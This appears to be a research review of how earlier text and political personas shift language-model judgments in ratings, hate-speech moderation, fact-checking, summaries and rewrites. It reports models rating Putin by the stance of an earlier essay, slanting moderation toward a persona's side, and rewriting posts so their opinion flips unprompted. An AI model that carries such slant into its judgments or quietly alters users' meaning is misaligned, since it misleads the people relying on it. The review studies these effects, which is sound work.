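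The size of τ doesn't always match the size of the change in accuracy. For Mistral 7B, the film reviews barely changed the probability of the original algebra answers (τ = 0.83), yet accuracy rose by 12%. For Llama 2 7B, τ was 9.91, meaning the original answers became roughly 20,000 times less likely in a typical case, but accuracy fell by only 13%. Much of that drop in probability may just reflect different wording, since a reply that opens with another phrase counts as a different answer even if it reaches the same result. To measure spillover, it would be safer to calculate τ for the judgment alone, such as the score or the label.

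Gupta and colleagues had several language models rank how different the earlier and later tasks were, and found that this difference correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy. The average length of the earlier answers did not predict the loss either. They conclude that the effect depends on the particular model as well as on the pair of tasks.

A conversation with no earlier text is a poor baseline for measuring political spillover. If a model scores CVs differently after writing a speech about immigration, any earlier writing task might have had the same effect. The fair comparison is a speech of similar length about something else.

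### After writing an essay

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), a study of GPT-4o, used a control of this sort. Its design comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. People who agree to write in favour of something they oppose often come to like it more, especially if they believe they chose to write.

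The first experiment had 150 separate conversations with GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, a negative one in another 50, and an essay on the normal distribution in statistics in the remaining 50. The researchers told GPT-4o it could choose freely which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. They then announced an "unrelated task", told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the earlier task, and asked for its true perceptions of Putin. GPT-4o used seven-point scales to rate his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision, and explained each rating.

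The model rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticising him. The average ratings, in standard deviations of all the ratings, were 1.04 after the positive essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after the negative one. The ratings shifted even though the stance had ended and the model had been told very clearly to disregard it. Every conversation included that instruction, so the experiment can't show how large the shift would have been without it.

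The second experiment, with 900 conversations, tested the effect of choice. Half of the requests offered a choice as before, and the rest required one kind of essay. The averages are again in standard deviations.

| Essay | Demanded | "Freely chosen" |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

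The gap appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice, and offering it a choice widened the gap by about a third.

Lehr and colleagues describe the effects as enormous by the standards of research on people. Cohen's *d* between the two Putin essays was 3.2 without choice and 4.2 with it. Because they come from repeated runs of one model, these figures overstate the effect's size relative to effects in people, and they don't measure how many points GPT-4o moved on the seven-point scale. Still, the shift is far too large to be chance, and unlike the rise in the face ratings, its direction depended on the stance.

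The cause of the shift is less clear. Lehr and colleagues consider a "context window" effect, in which praise earlier in the input makes further praise more likely. They accept that this may explain why the model shifted even when it had no choice about the essay, which is unusual in people. But they argue that such an effect should not depend on choice, so the extra shift when the model was given a choice suggests something like human consistency and a rudimentary "self". To rule out better essays as the cause, they had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were about him. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

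The argument is weakest where it moves from choice to a self, because the offer of a choice is also text in the model's context. A reader who learns that someone freely chose to praise Putin will guess that the writer likes him, and will be less sure if an employer ordered the essay. A model trained to continue human writing could draw the same inference about the assistant whose words it is producing, and then answer the questions accordingly. GPT-4o's training text probably also included many descriptions of dissonance experiments, in which freely chosen essays change people's minds and compulsory ones mostly don't. Both explanations predict the extra shift without a self. Steven Lehr, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), takes the results as a hint that models are "picking up on other, less rational aspects of our psychology", which could be true under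 any of these explanations.

The study later appeared in *PNAS* with "cognitive dissonance" in its title. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* that Lehr's open questions at the time included how consistently the result would replicate and whether other models would show it. GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and the effect could be larger, smaller or absent in its successors.

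It is also unclear whether writing the essay mattered. GPT-4o had the researchers' request in its context too, and a request that describes praise of Putin as more useful may suggest what the user wants to hear. To help separate these causes, researchers could paste each of the 600 essays into a new conversation as a stranger's work, ask the same four questions, and see how much of the shift remains. If most of it remains, reading an essay is enough to cause it, but if it mostly disappears, the model's authorship or the request must be responsible.

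The study's main limitation as evidence of spillover is that its later question was closely related to the essay. The researchers called the question unrelated, but GPT-4o wrote about Putin and then rated him on qualities that an essay about him would naturally discuss. This is closer to the survey questions about foreign reporters than to a speech followed by a CV. If relatedness matters, the study measured the effect near its largest. A rating of another country's leader might shift less, and a job applicant's score might not shift at all. A follow-up study could easily test this by keeping the same essays, control and analysis and changing only the final question.

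## Content moderation under political personas

Giving a model a political persona changes which posts it labels as hateful. The share it flags usually changes by a few percentage points for posts about race, religion or gender, but the gap between left-wing and right-wing personas can exceed 20 points for posts that attack a political group. In all of these experiments the model still had the persona while it judged the posts, and in the main experiment the prompt included an instruction to apply the persona's biases.

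### The Political Compass Test

Many researchers measure how far left or right a persona moves a model with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that has been online since 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers produce two scores between −10 and +10, one running from the economic left to the right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. On the test's chart, a "top-right" persona is right-wing and authoritarian, and a "bottom-left" one is left-wing and libertarian.

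The Political Compass Test works poorly as a measure of a model's own opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to ten models of the time. Without an instruction to pick an option, most of the GPT models never picked one. GPT-4 rarely did so even when the prompt said that the user would otherwise lose their job. When models did answer, small changes in wording changed the results. Telling GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

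The scoring has problems too. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the unpublished formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website. They found that 18 propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Answering "strongly disagree" to everything gives about (0, +4.4), so a model that always picks this option regardless of content looks authoritarian, while one that answers at random lands near the centre on average and looks moderate. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they tested, scored near the centre, but its individual answers leaned in a consistent direction no more often than chance.

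*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports about 3,000 tests on models given extra training on one of eight datasets, and finds that the type of dataset had no significant effect on the results. The test may be insensitive, or the extra training may have done little to change the models' politics.

These flaws matter less when researchers only compare personas with one another under the same prompt. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale. Seven open models, meaning models that anyone can download, took the test as each of 200,000 synthetic people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Most personas landed in the bottom left whichever model played them, but the larger models spread them more widely. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of the chart and Llama 3.1 8B covered 35%. (The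 number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

Bernardelle and colleagues then added a political label to every description. The "right-authoritarian" label moved all seven models in the intended direction, including Llama 3.1 70B by 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis. The "left-libertarian" label was less reliable. It moved every model towards the libertarian end, but it also moved three of the four small models to the economic right, including Qwen2.5 7B by 2.8 points. A left-wing label therefore doesn't always produce left-wing answers, which is a reason to check a persona's position before using it in another experiment.

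### From the compass to moderation

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, made that check the first stage of a moderation experiment. They used three text models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B) and three that also process images (Idefics3 8B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B). The experiment had three steps:

1. Each model took the compass test as each of the 200,000 personas.
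2. For each model, the researchers picked the 100 most extreme personas in each corner of the chart. The selection score gave 60% of the weight to distance from the centre and 40% to closeness to the corner's diagonal. They also picked a second set of 400, the 200 furthest left and the 200 furthest right on economics alone.
3. Each model labelled the same material once under every persona. The corner personas judged 10,000 posts about identity groups, such as Muslims, women and white people, and 458 image memes from Facebook. The economic personas judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups.

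Each model has its own map of the personas, so "extreme" means something different for each. In the compass study by Bernardelle and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's personas covered only 12% of the top-left quarter, while the 70B model's covered 38%. The small model's most extreme personas are probably milder, which may partly explain any weaker effect in a small model.

Personas hardly changed the accuracy of the text models. Averaged over the four corners, it rose from 77.4% to 78.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 78.0% to 78.3% for the 70B model and from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. Two of the image models lost about a point or less. Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, although Civelli and colleagues call the changes negligible for all the models. With personas, Qwen2.5-VL 7B almost stopped flagging memes and missed at least 90% of the hateful ones.

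The detection rate, the share of items a model labels hateful whether or not the label is right, varied more:

| Model | Top right | Top left | Bottom right | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.1% | 28.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| Idefics3 8B (memes) | 10.1% | 11.2% | 11.8% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (memes) | 3.2% | 3.0% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
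| Qwen2.5-VL 32B (memes) | 48.6% | 48.1% | 45.1% | 53.2% |

Bottom-left personas flagged the most content in five of the six models, but top-right personas flagged the least in only three.

For Llama 3.1 70B, the published precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of hateful posts that the model catches) show how the detection rate can change while accuracy stays nearly still. They imply that about 218 of every 1,000 posts are hateful by the dataset's labels, which gives these counts:

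| Per 1,000 posts, Llama 3.1 70B | Top right | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 315 | 367 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 161 | 182 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 154 | 185 |
| Hateful posts missed | 57 | 36 |
| Correct labels | 789 | 779 |

Switching from top-right to bottom-left personas adds 52 flags per 1,000 posts. Of these, 21 are correct and 31 are on harmless posts, so the number of correct labels falls by only 10. A platform that monitored only accuracy would see almost no change, even though more people would have harmless posts flagged.

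Civelli and colleagues don't give detection rates without a persona, but these can be estimated from the accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall). If the runs without a persona used the same posts, Llama 3.1 8B flagged about 35% of them, the 70B model about 36% and Qwen2.5 32B about 32%. These rates are close to the bottom-left rate for the 70B model and Qwen, but higher than the rate in any corner for the 8B model. The gap between the corners therefore seems to come less from left-wing personas making the models stricter than from other personas making them more lenient.

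### Agreement between personas

Because opposite changes can cancel out in a detection rate, Civelli and colleagues also compared personas in pairs, using Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which two personas give the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each persona flags posts. The value is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

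| Model | Identity posts, same corner | Identity posts, different corners | Political posts, same side | Political posts, opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

Personas with similar politics agreed more in every case. The difference was larger for political posts, and it grew with model size.

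Much of the disagreement between personas is unrelated to their positions on the political compass, however. The raw agreement figures for Llama 3.1 70B imply that a top-right and a bottom-left persona label about 95 of every 1,000 identity posts differently, nearly twice the 52 that the detection rates alone would suggest. But two top-right personas also differ on about 67, and two bottom-left personas on about 43. More than half of the disagreement between opposite corners would therefore probably remain if the personas shared the same politics. Random variation in the model's answers may account for some of what remains, and the rest must come from other details in the persona descriptions.

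### Hate aimed at the left and the right

The clearest partisan effect appeared in the posts that attack political groups. To compare left-wing and right-wing personas, Civelli and colleagues used an odds ratio. If *p*_L and *p*_R are the shares of posts that the model flags under left-wing and right-wing personas, the ratio is

OR = [*p*_L / (1 − *p*_L)] / [*p*_R / (1 − *p*_R)]

A value above 1 means that left-wing personas flag more, and a value below 1 means that right-wing personas do.

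| Target of the post | OR, Llama 3.1 8B | OR, Qwen2.5 32B | OR, Llama 3.1 70B | Flagged by 70B, left personas | Flagged by 70B, right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 63.1% | 75.9% |
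| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 53.9% | 61.6% |

The smallest model flagged more attacks on everyone, including conservatives, under left-wing personas. The two larger models flagged more of the attacks on the persona's own side. Under left-wing personas, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 198 more out of 1,000 attacks on left-wingers than it did under right-wing personas, and 128 fewer out of 1,000 attacks on right-wingers.

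Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in small models. In *SubData*, they gave 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing personas to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had them label 25,000 posts about identity groups. Left-wing personas flagged more posts about all ten groups, although the researchers had expected right-wing personas to be more protective of men, white people and Christians. The overall gap was 7.1 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers suggest that small models may be unable to play a persona with nuance, so the persona makes them stricter or more lenient about everything.

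The two sizes of Llama 3.1 give the best evidence that size matters, since they belong to the same family. Qwen2.5 32B fits the pattern, but it also differs from both Llama models in design and training. Three models are too few to show how the effect grows with size, or whether it persists in the much stronger models now in use.

The dataset's annotators labelled all 688 political posts as hateful, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. By the dataset's labels, a right-wing persona that lets through 59% of the attacks on left-wingers is missing hate speech. A left-wing persona that flags more of them scores better, but it might also flag ordinary criticism of the left. Testing for that would require harmless posts about the same groups.

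### Hate speech under 300 versions of the prompt

Civelli and colleagues used one prompt wording per dataset. Every persona got the same wording, so the wording can't have caused the differences between personas, but another wording might have made those differences larger or smaller. Debevc and colleagues addressed this by varying the prompt systematically. They tested eight open models with no persona, a centrist persona and one persona for each corner of the political compass. Four of the models were from the Gemma 3 family (1B to 27B) and four were from Qwen 3 (4B to 32B).

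Debevc and colleagues varied the opening context of their hate-speech prompts, the phrasing of the instruction, the length and wording of the persona, and the identity group that the posts might target. For each model and persona, they drew 300 of the 6,000 possible combinations with Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each option of each factor appear about equally often. Each of the ten target groups therefore appeared in about 30 combinations. The sample is good for estimating the average effect of each factor but less suited to showing how particular factors interact.

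The 13,320 posts came from the collection that Civelli and colleagues used for identity posts, balanced so that half were hateful. Debevc and colleagues read off the probability that each model assigned to "hate" instead of sampling answers. They then expressed each factor's effect on the average probability as a standard deviation. The political persona and its wording accounted for at most 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. The phrasing of the instruction accounted for 0.06 to 0.10 in seven of the models and 0.22 in Gemma 3 1B.

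Debevc and colleagues describe the persona effects as modest compared with those of model size and target group. The effects of size and target group can be seen in AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen hateful post as more likely to be hateful than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Without a persona, Gemma 3 1B scored between 0.48 and 0.56, depending on the target group, and Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Averaged over all eight models, AUC was 0.57 for posts about women and 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people.

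Moderation quality depends on the model and the target. But the comparison with personas is weaker than it looks, because it uses two different measures. AUC depends only on how a model ranks posts. If a persona raised the hate probability the model assigns to every post without changing their order, AUC would stay the same, but the model would flag more posts. A fair comparison would report AUC under each persona, or the average probability for each model and target group.

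### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' results on identity posts are compatible, although Civelli and colleagues warn of ideological bias and Debevc and colleagues call the effects modest. For Llama 3.1 70B, the four corner detection rates in Civelli and colleagues' experiment have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The persona effects in Debevc and colleagues' experiment range from about 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the model. Measured this way, the "modest" effects are at least as large as the 5-point gap that worried Civelli and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because an average probability isn't the same as a share of flagged posts, and the two samples contained different proportions of hateful posts.

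The largest effects in the first study involved posts attacking political groups, which Debevc and colleagues did not include. They also pooled all ten identity groups when they calculated the persona effect, so opposite changes for different groups could cancel out. A standard deviation also doesn't show whether left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones.

Running the 300 prompt configurations on the posts about political groups would be the best way to connect the studies. If right-wing personas still flagged more attacks on the right under most wordings, the effect would be much more convincing.

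### A sentiment task with 30 topics

Debevc and colleagues also had the models decide whether a debate topic was positive or negative towards its target. This task has a reference answer that shouldn't depend on anyone's politics. Models did best without a persona. The centrist persona lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, left-wing personas by 9.9 and right-wing ones by 11.1. The left-wing and right-wing drops are each equivalent to about three of the 30 topics.

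A likely reason is that a model in a partisan role gives the role's attitude to the subject instead of the attitude expressed in the text. Even larger models did badly on some topics, including voter photo ID, mandatory retirement and abstinence-only sex education. The gap between political roles grew with model size in both families. Thirty topics are too few to show which side makes more mistakes, but the results suggest that a partisan persona can make a model worse at a task, as well as stricter or more lenient.

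### Politics or something else in the persona

Civelli and colleagues instructed the model to decide whether the persona would consider a post hateful, and to make its analysis reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview". A model that flags fewer attacks on liberals when playing a right-wing character is therefore following its instructions, not showing spillover. The result provides no direct evidence about the effects of a stance that has ended.

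The personas differed in age, occupation and temperament as well as politics. One top-right persona is a business developer who wants investment whatever the environmental cost. Two bottom-left personas are a graduate student who organises protests and a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. In the 200,000-persona study by Bernardelle and colleagues, personas connected with history tended to be further left and those connected with business further right, so choosing personas by their compass position also selects for occupation.

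A persona's personality may affect moderation even when the persona has no political stance. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types also lead models to label hate speech differently. A model given a combative persona might tolerate more abuse, whatever the persona's politics.

The scoring of the compass test might also explain part of the lower detection rates at the top, or authoritarian end, of the chart. Disagreeing with every statement on the test produces an authoritarian score, so a persona that makes a model more inclined to say no would tend to move up the chart. It would also make the model say no more often when asked whether a post is hateful. Researchers could check this by asking in half of the trials whether the post is acceptable, so that answering "no" flags it.

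In the larger models, right-wing personas flagged fewer attacks on the left and more attacks on the right. A general tolerance of abuse or a habit of saying no cannot easily explain this reversal, because either one should lower the detection rate for every target. This is good evidence that the political content of the personas matters, at least when the posts are political too.

In a more controlled experiment, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, added either "black" or "conservative" to persona descriptions that stated no race or ideology. Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B then rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Average ratings under the two versions differed by at most 0.09 points in either model, both for anti-Black posts and for posts in African-American English. Ratings of individual posts could differ much more. Qwen2 rated one friendly greeting that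 contained a reclaimed slur 2.3 points less toxic under the Black personas than under the conservative ones.

This design holds the rest of the description constant, but it has no left-wing version, and both models are small and old. Its near-zero averages may not apply to larger models, which followed personas more closely in the other experiments. A study could measure how much of the partisan gap comes from politics alone by adding "left-wing" or "right-wing" to the same neutral descriptions and having a current model judge the attacks on political groups.

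## Factual judgments and summaries under political personas

A political persona can change how a model judges factual claims, but there is less evidence for this than for effects on moderation, and some of it conflicts. The effects on rewritten posts and summaries are easier to see. A summary can favor one side even if every statement in it is true, so a reader may not notice the bias. In most of these experiments, the persona or role still applied while the model did the task.

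### Telling bias from carelessness

In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want. A drop in accuracy isn't enough to show that a model does this, because a model playing a partisan might make more mistakes just because it portrays partisans as careless, and those mistakes might not favour either side.

Dan Kahan and colleagues separated the two in a study of people, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). Participants saw crime figures for cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and had to say which conclusion the figures supported. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. The invented figures below follow the same design.

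| Cities | First column | Second column | Share in first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Without a ban | 60 | 15 | 80% |

If the column headings are "crime fell" and "crime rose", the cities with a ban did worse, because crime fell in 67% of them and in 80% of the others. If the headings are swapped, the cities with a ban did better. The calculation is equally hard in both versions, and so is avoiding the mistake of comparing 200 with 60 and ignoring the second column.

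For a model, let *a*(L, for) be the accuracy of a left-wing persona when the figures favour the ban, and *a*(L, against) its accuracy when they don't. With R for a right-wing persona, the partisan effect is

½ [*a*(L, for) − *a*(L, against) + *a*(R, against) − *a*(R, for)]

Suppose the left-wing persona scores 80% when the figures favour the ban and 60% when they don't, while the right-wing persona scores 65% and 75%. The effect is ½ × (20 + 10) = 15 percentage points. General carelessness lowers all four accuracies and cancels out. A belief the model holds under both personas, such as that gun bans work, also cancels out because it increases one difference by as much as it reduces the other.

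Headline tests need a similar balance. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to build a balanced set. The researchers started with 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and had a representative sample of people rate each headline's political leaning. They dropped 43 that favoured neither side, then drew 33 from each of four groups: true left-leaning, true right-leaning, false left-leaning and false right-leaning. Most of the true headlines came from Reuters and the Associated Press, but 38% came from fact-checking sites, so the set also included true claims that fact-checkers had thought worth checking.

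As with moderation, overall accuracy can hide a bias. If a right-wing persona makes a model reject six more of the true left-leaning headlines and six more of the false left-leaning ones, its accuracy on the 132 headlines doesn't change, so researchers need to report results separately for true and false headlines of each political leaning.

Party cues can also affect a model with no persona. In *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), older models judged whether political statements were true, with or without being told the speaker's party. For Llama 2 70B, naming the party raised accuracy on Democrats' statements from 48.2% to 73.9% and lowered it on Republicans' statements from 60.2% to 57.1%. These figures seem to conflict with the paper's other finding that the model did best overall with the statement alone. The gain on Democrats' statements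 should outweigh the loss unless Republicans made more than eight times as many statements. Using the speaker's party also isn't spillover in the strict sense, because the party is information about the statement.

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, tested ChatGPT-3.5 under 19 personas, four of them political, on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and ethics. As a Trump supporter, the model scored 27% lower on moral questions than as an Obama supporter. On college maths it scored 39% lower, even after the researchers excluded questions that it declined to answer under either persona. It declined one chemistry question, saying that Trump supporters care about the president's policies, not science. One of the instructions partly invited this by telling the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities". Telling the model not to stereotype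 had little effect in tests with religion and disability personas. GPT-4-Turbo showed less bias than the other models tested, and all of them are now obsolete.

### Do models reason like human partisans?

Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, which tested whether models without personas respond as people do to cues that encourage partisan or careful thinking.

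One study took four experiments on political opinion, published between 2013 and 2016 with 8,558 participants in total, and ran them on ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one experiment, participants read about a 2007 energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, which made them follow their party more closely. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law. The models received the same text and questions.

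To compare models with people, Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which measures whether two lists rank the experimental conditions in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Of the 22 correlations the researchers could calculate, only three were positive and statistically significant. The highest was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. Many others could not be calculated because the models declined to give an opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined too often to be included in any of the four comparisons.

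These comparisons can't detect much. In another experiment, which had 12 conditions, even a correlation of 0.50 for GPT-4o mini was not significant. A model without a party also has no affiliation to defend when it gets a cue about justifying one, so it would be surprising if it reacted as a loyal Democrat or Republican does.

Pate and colleagues tested personas on one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes. They gave some of the models descriptions that matched the original participants in party, ideology, age, income and other traits. The answers changed, but all the correlations with the human results stayed below 0.24. The personas had the same mix of parties as the original sample, so opposite shifts in left-wing and right-wing personas could have cancelled out. The test shows that the simulated public didn't behave like the real one, but it doesn't compare a left-wing persona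 with a right-wing one.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Pate and colleagues test whether a model's answers change in the same pattern as people's, while spillover only requires that the model's answers change. If the context moved a model's opinions in exactly the opposite direction from people's, tau would be −1 even though the context had a strong effect.

One of their side results is more relevant to spillover. In the fourth experiment, every condition used the same arguments for and against a policy, and only the surrounding information about parties and the issue's importance changed. For most models, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small 4, the gap between their strength ratings for the two sides' arguments still varied a lot across conditions. Each condition had only about 50 answers per model, so part of the variation may be noise.

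### Endorsing loaded messages

Personas have a clearer effect when models are asked whether they would support a message. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to endorse a text. The models answered as a typical social media user, a left-leaning one or a right-leaning one. Half of the texts used a persuasion technique: a slogan, name-calling, loaded language or an appeal to fear or prejudice. The table gives the average scores estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

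| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, no technique | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 | 0.08 |
| Tweets, with technique | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 | 1.02 |
| News, no technique | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 | 0.24 |
| News, with technique | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 | 0.52 |

The gap between the two partisan personas' endorsement of tweets grew from almost nothing to a full point when the tweets used a persuasion technique. Both personas endorsed tweets more than the typical user did.

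The right-leaning persona may have endorsed the loaded tweets for their content, so the result doesn't establish that the models portray right-wing users as fond of propaganda. All the tweets were about the war in Ukraine, and the analysis doesn't account for which side each one supported. The loaded tweets may have more often expressed views that the models associate with the right. Antelmi and colleagues note that outlets with different politics tend to use different techniques. Rewriting each message in a plain and a loaded version, with the same claim in both, would separate the effect of the technique from that of the content.

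Endorsing a slogan is also different from judging it true, since a person can think a slogan is accurate and not want to share it, or share it without caring whether it is accurate. And because the task is to say what a partisan user would endorse, a partisan answer follows the instructions.

### From one question to another

No one can test a persona on every question, so it matters whether its effect on one question predicts its effect on another. The closest test is by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's choice between two answers, A and B, moved:

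*d* = log [P(A | persona 1) / P(B | persona 1)] − log [P(A | persona 2) / P(B | persona 2)]

If a model picks A 60% of the time under the first persona and 50% under the second, *d* is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

The study covered 57 attributes and seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version with further training to follow instructions. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict each effect in the trained model, *y*, by multiplying the base model's effect by a fixed number. They learned the multiplier from 181 questions and tested it on 45 new ones. The score for the predictions ŷ was

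*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ*y*²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting no effect every time. A single multiplier for all attributes scored between 0.62 and 0.79, depending on the pair. Separate multipliers for each combination of attribute and type of task added at most about 0.03.

These are good predictions, but each one uses the base model's effect on the same question. Only the relationship between two versions of a model carries over to new questions. Someone who has measured a persona's effect on a question about guns still has to test a question about abortion to learn its effect there.

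Even that relationship depended on the wording of the prompt. After the researchers reworded the prompts, learning new multipliers worked better than rescaling the old ones in all six pairs they tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt often disrupted the relationship less. A persona effect measured with a single prompt should therefore be retested with at least a few rewordings before anyone relies on it, even for the same model.

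### Selection, wording and false statements

Summaries give a model more room for bias than true-or-false questions do, because a summary has to leave things out. Suppose a report finds that a rent cap lowered rents by 5% and cut the building of new homes by 10%. A summary in favour of the cap could slant these findings in three ways.

| Type of slant | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | "The cap lowered rents by 5%." | List the report's findings and see which are missing |
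| Wording | "The cap spared tenants 5% of their rent, while building dipped by 10%." | Compare the tone with that of the report or of other summaries |
| False statement | "The cap lowered rents by 15%." | Check each claim against the report |

Checking each claim in a summary finds only the false statement. The other two examples would pass.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measured selection directly, using legal roles instead of political ones. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarised 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. For criminal cases, the models wrote as a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney or with no role. Other models then listed the facts in each decision, labelled them as favourable or unfavourable to the defence, and checked which ones each summary included. The slant of a summary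 is

share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

The summaries written for defence attorneys scored 0.01 or 0.04, depending on which model labelled them, and those for prosecutors scored 0.00 or 0.02. The summaries written with no role scored about 0.05 with either labelling model, so their selection of facts favoured the defence slightly more than that of the defence summaries. All these differences are small compared with the variation between versions of the analysis.

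Three people with legal training reached a quite different conclusion after reading summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. Five cases are a small sample, but the contrast is large.

The prompts probably explain the mismatch. The defence prompt called for arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of likely counterarguments, while the prosecutor prompt, following Swiss law, called for evidence on both sides. The selection measure counts a damaging fact as included even if the summary mentions it only to rebut it, so a summary can score as balanced but still seem one-sided to a lawyer. Most of the slant the lawyers noticed was therefore requested in the prompts.

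Cho and colleagues also warn that models could infer a user's role from earlier interactions and slant later summaries without being told to. They recommend that software passing work between steps should not silently keep an assumed role. Slanting of this kind would be spillover from an ended stance, but they didn't test for it. A simple test would be to have a model write a defence brief, then ask it for a neutral summary of a different case.

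### Rewriting posts with seven political prefixes

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. A set of text classifiers scored each post from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour), and the model's added slant was the new score minus the old one.

The models changed opinions even without a political prompt. The table shows the share of posts whose score crossed from one side to the other for Gemma 3 12B and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

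| Topic | Gemma, against to for | Gemma, for to against | Luna, against to for | Luna, for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
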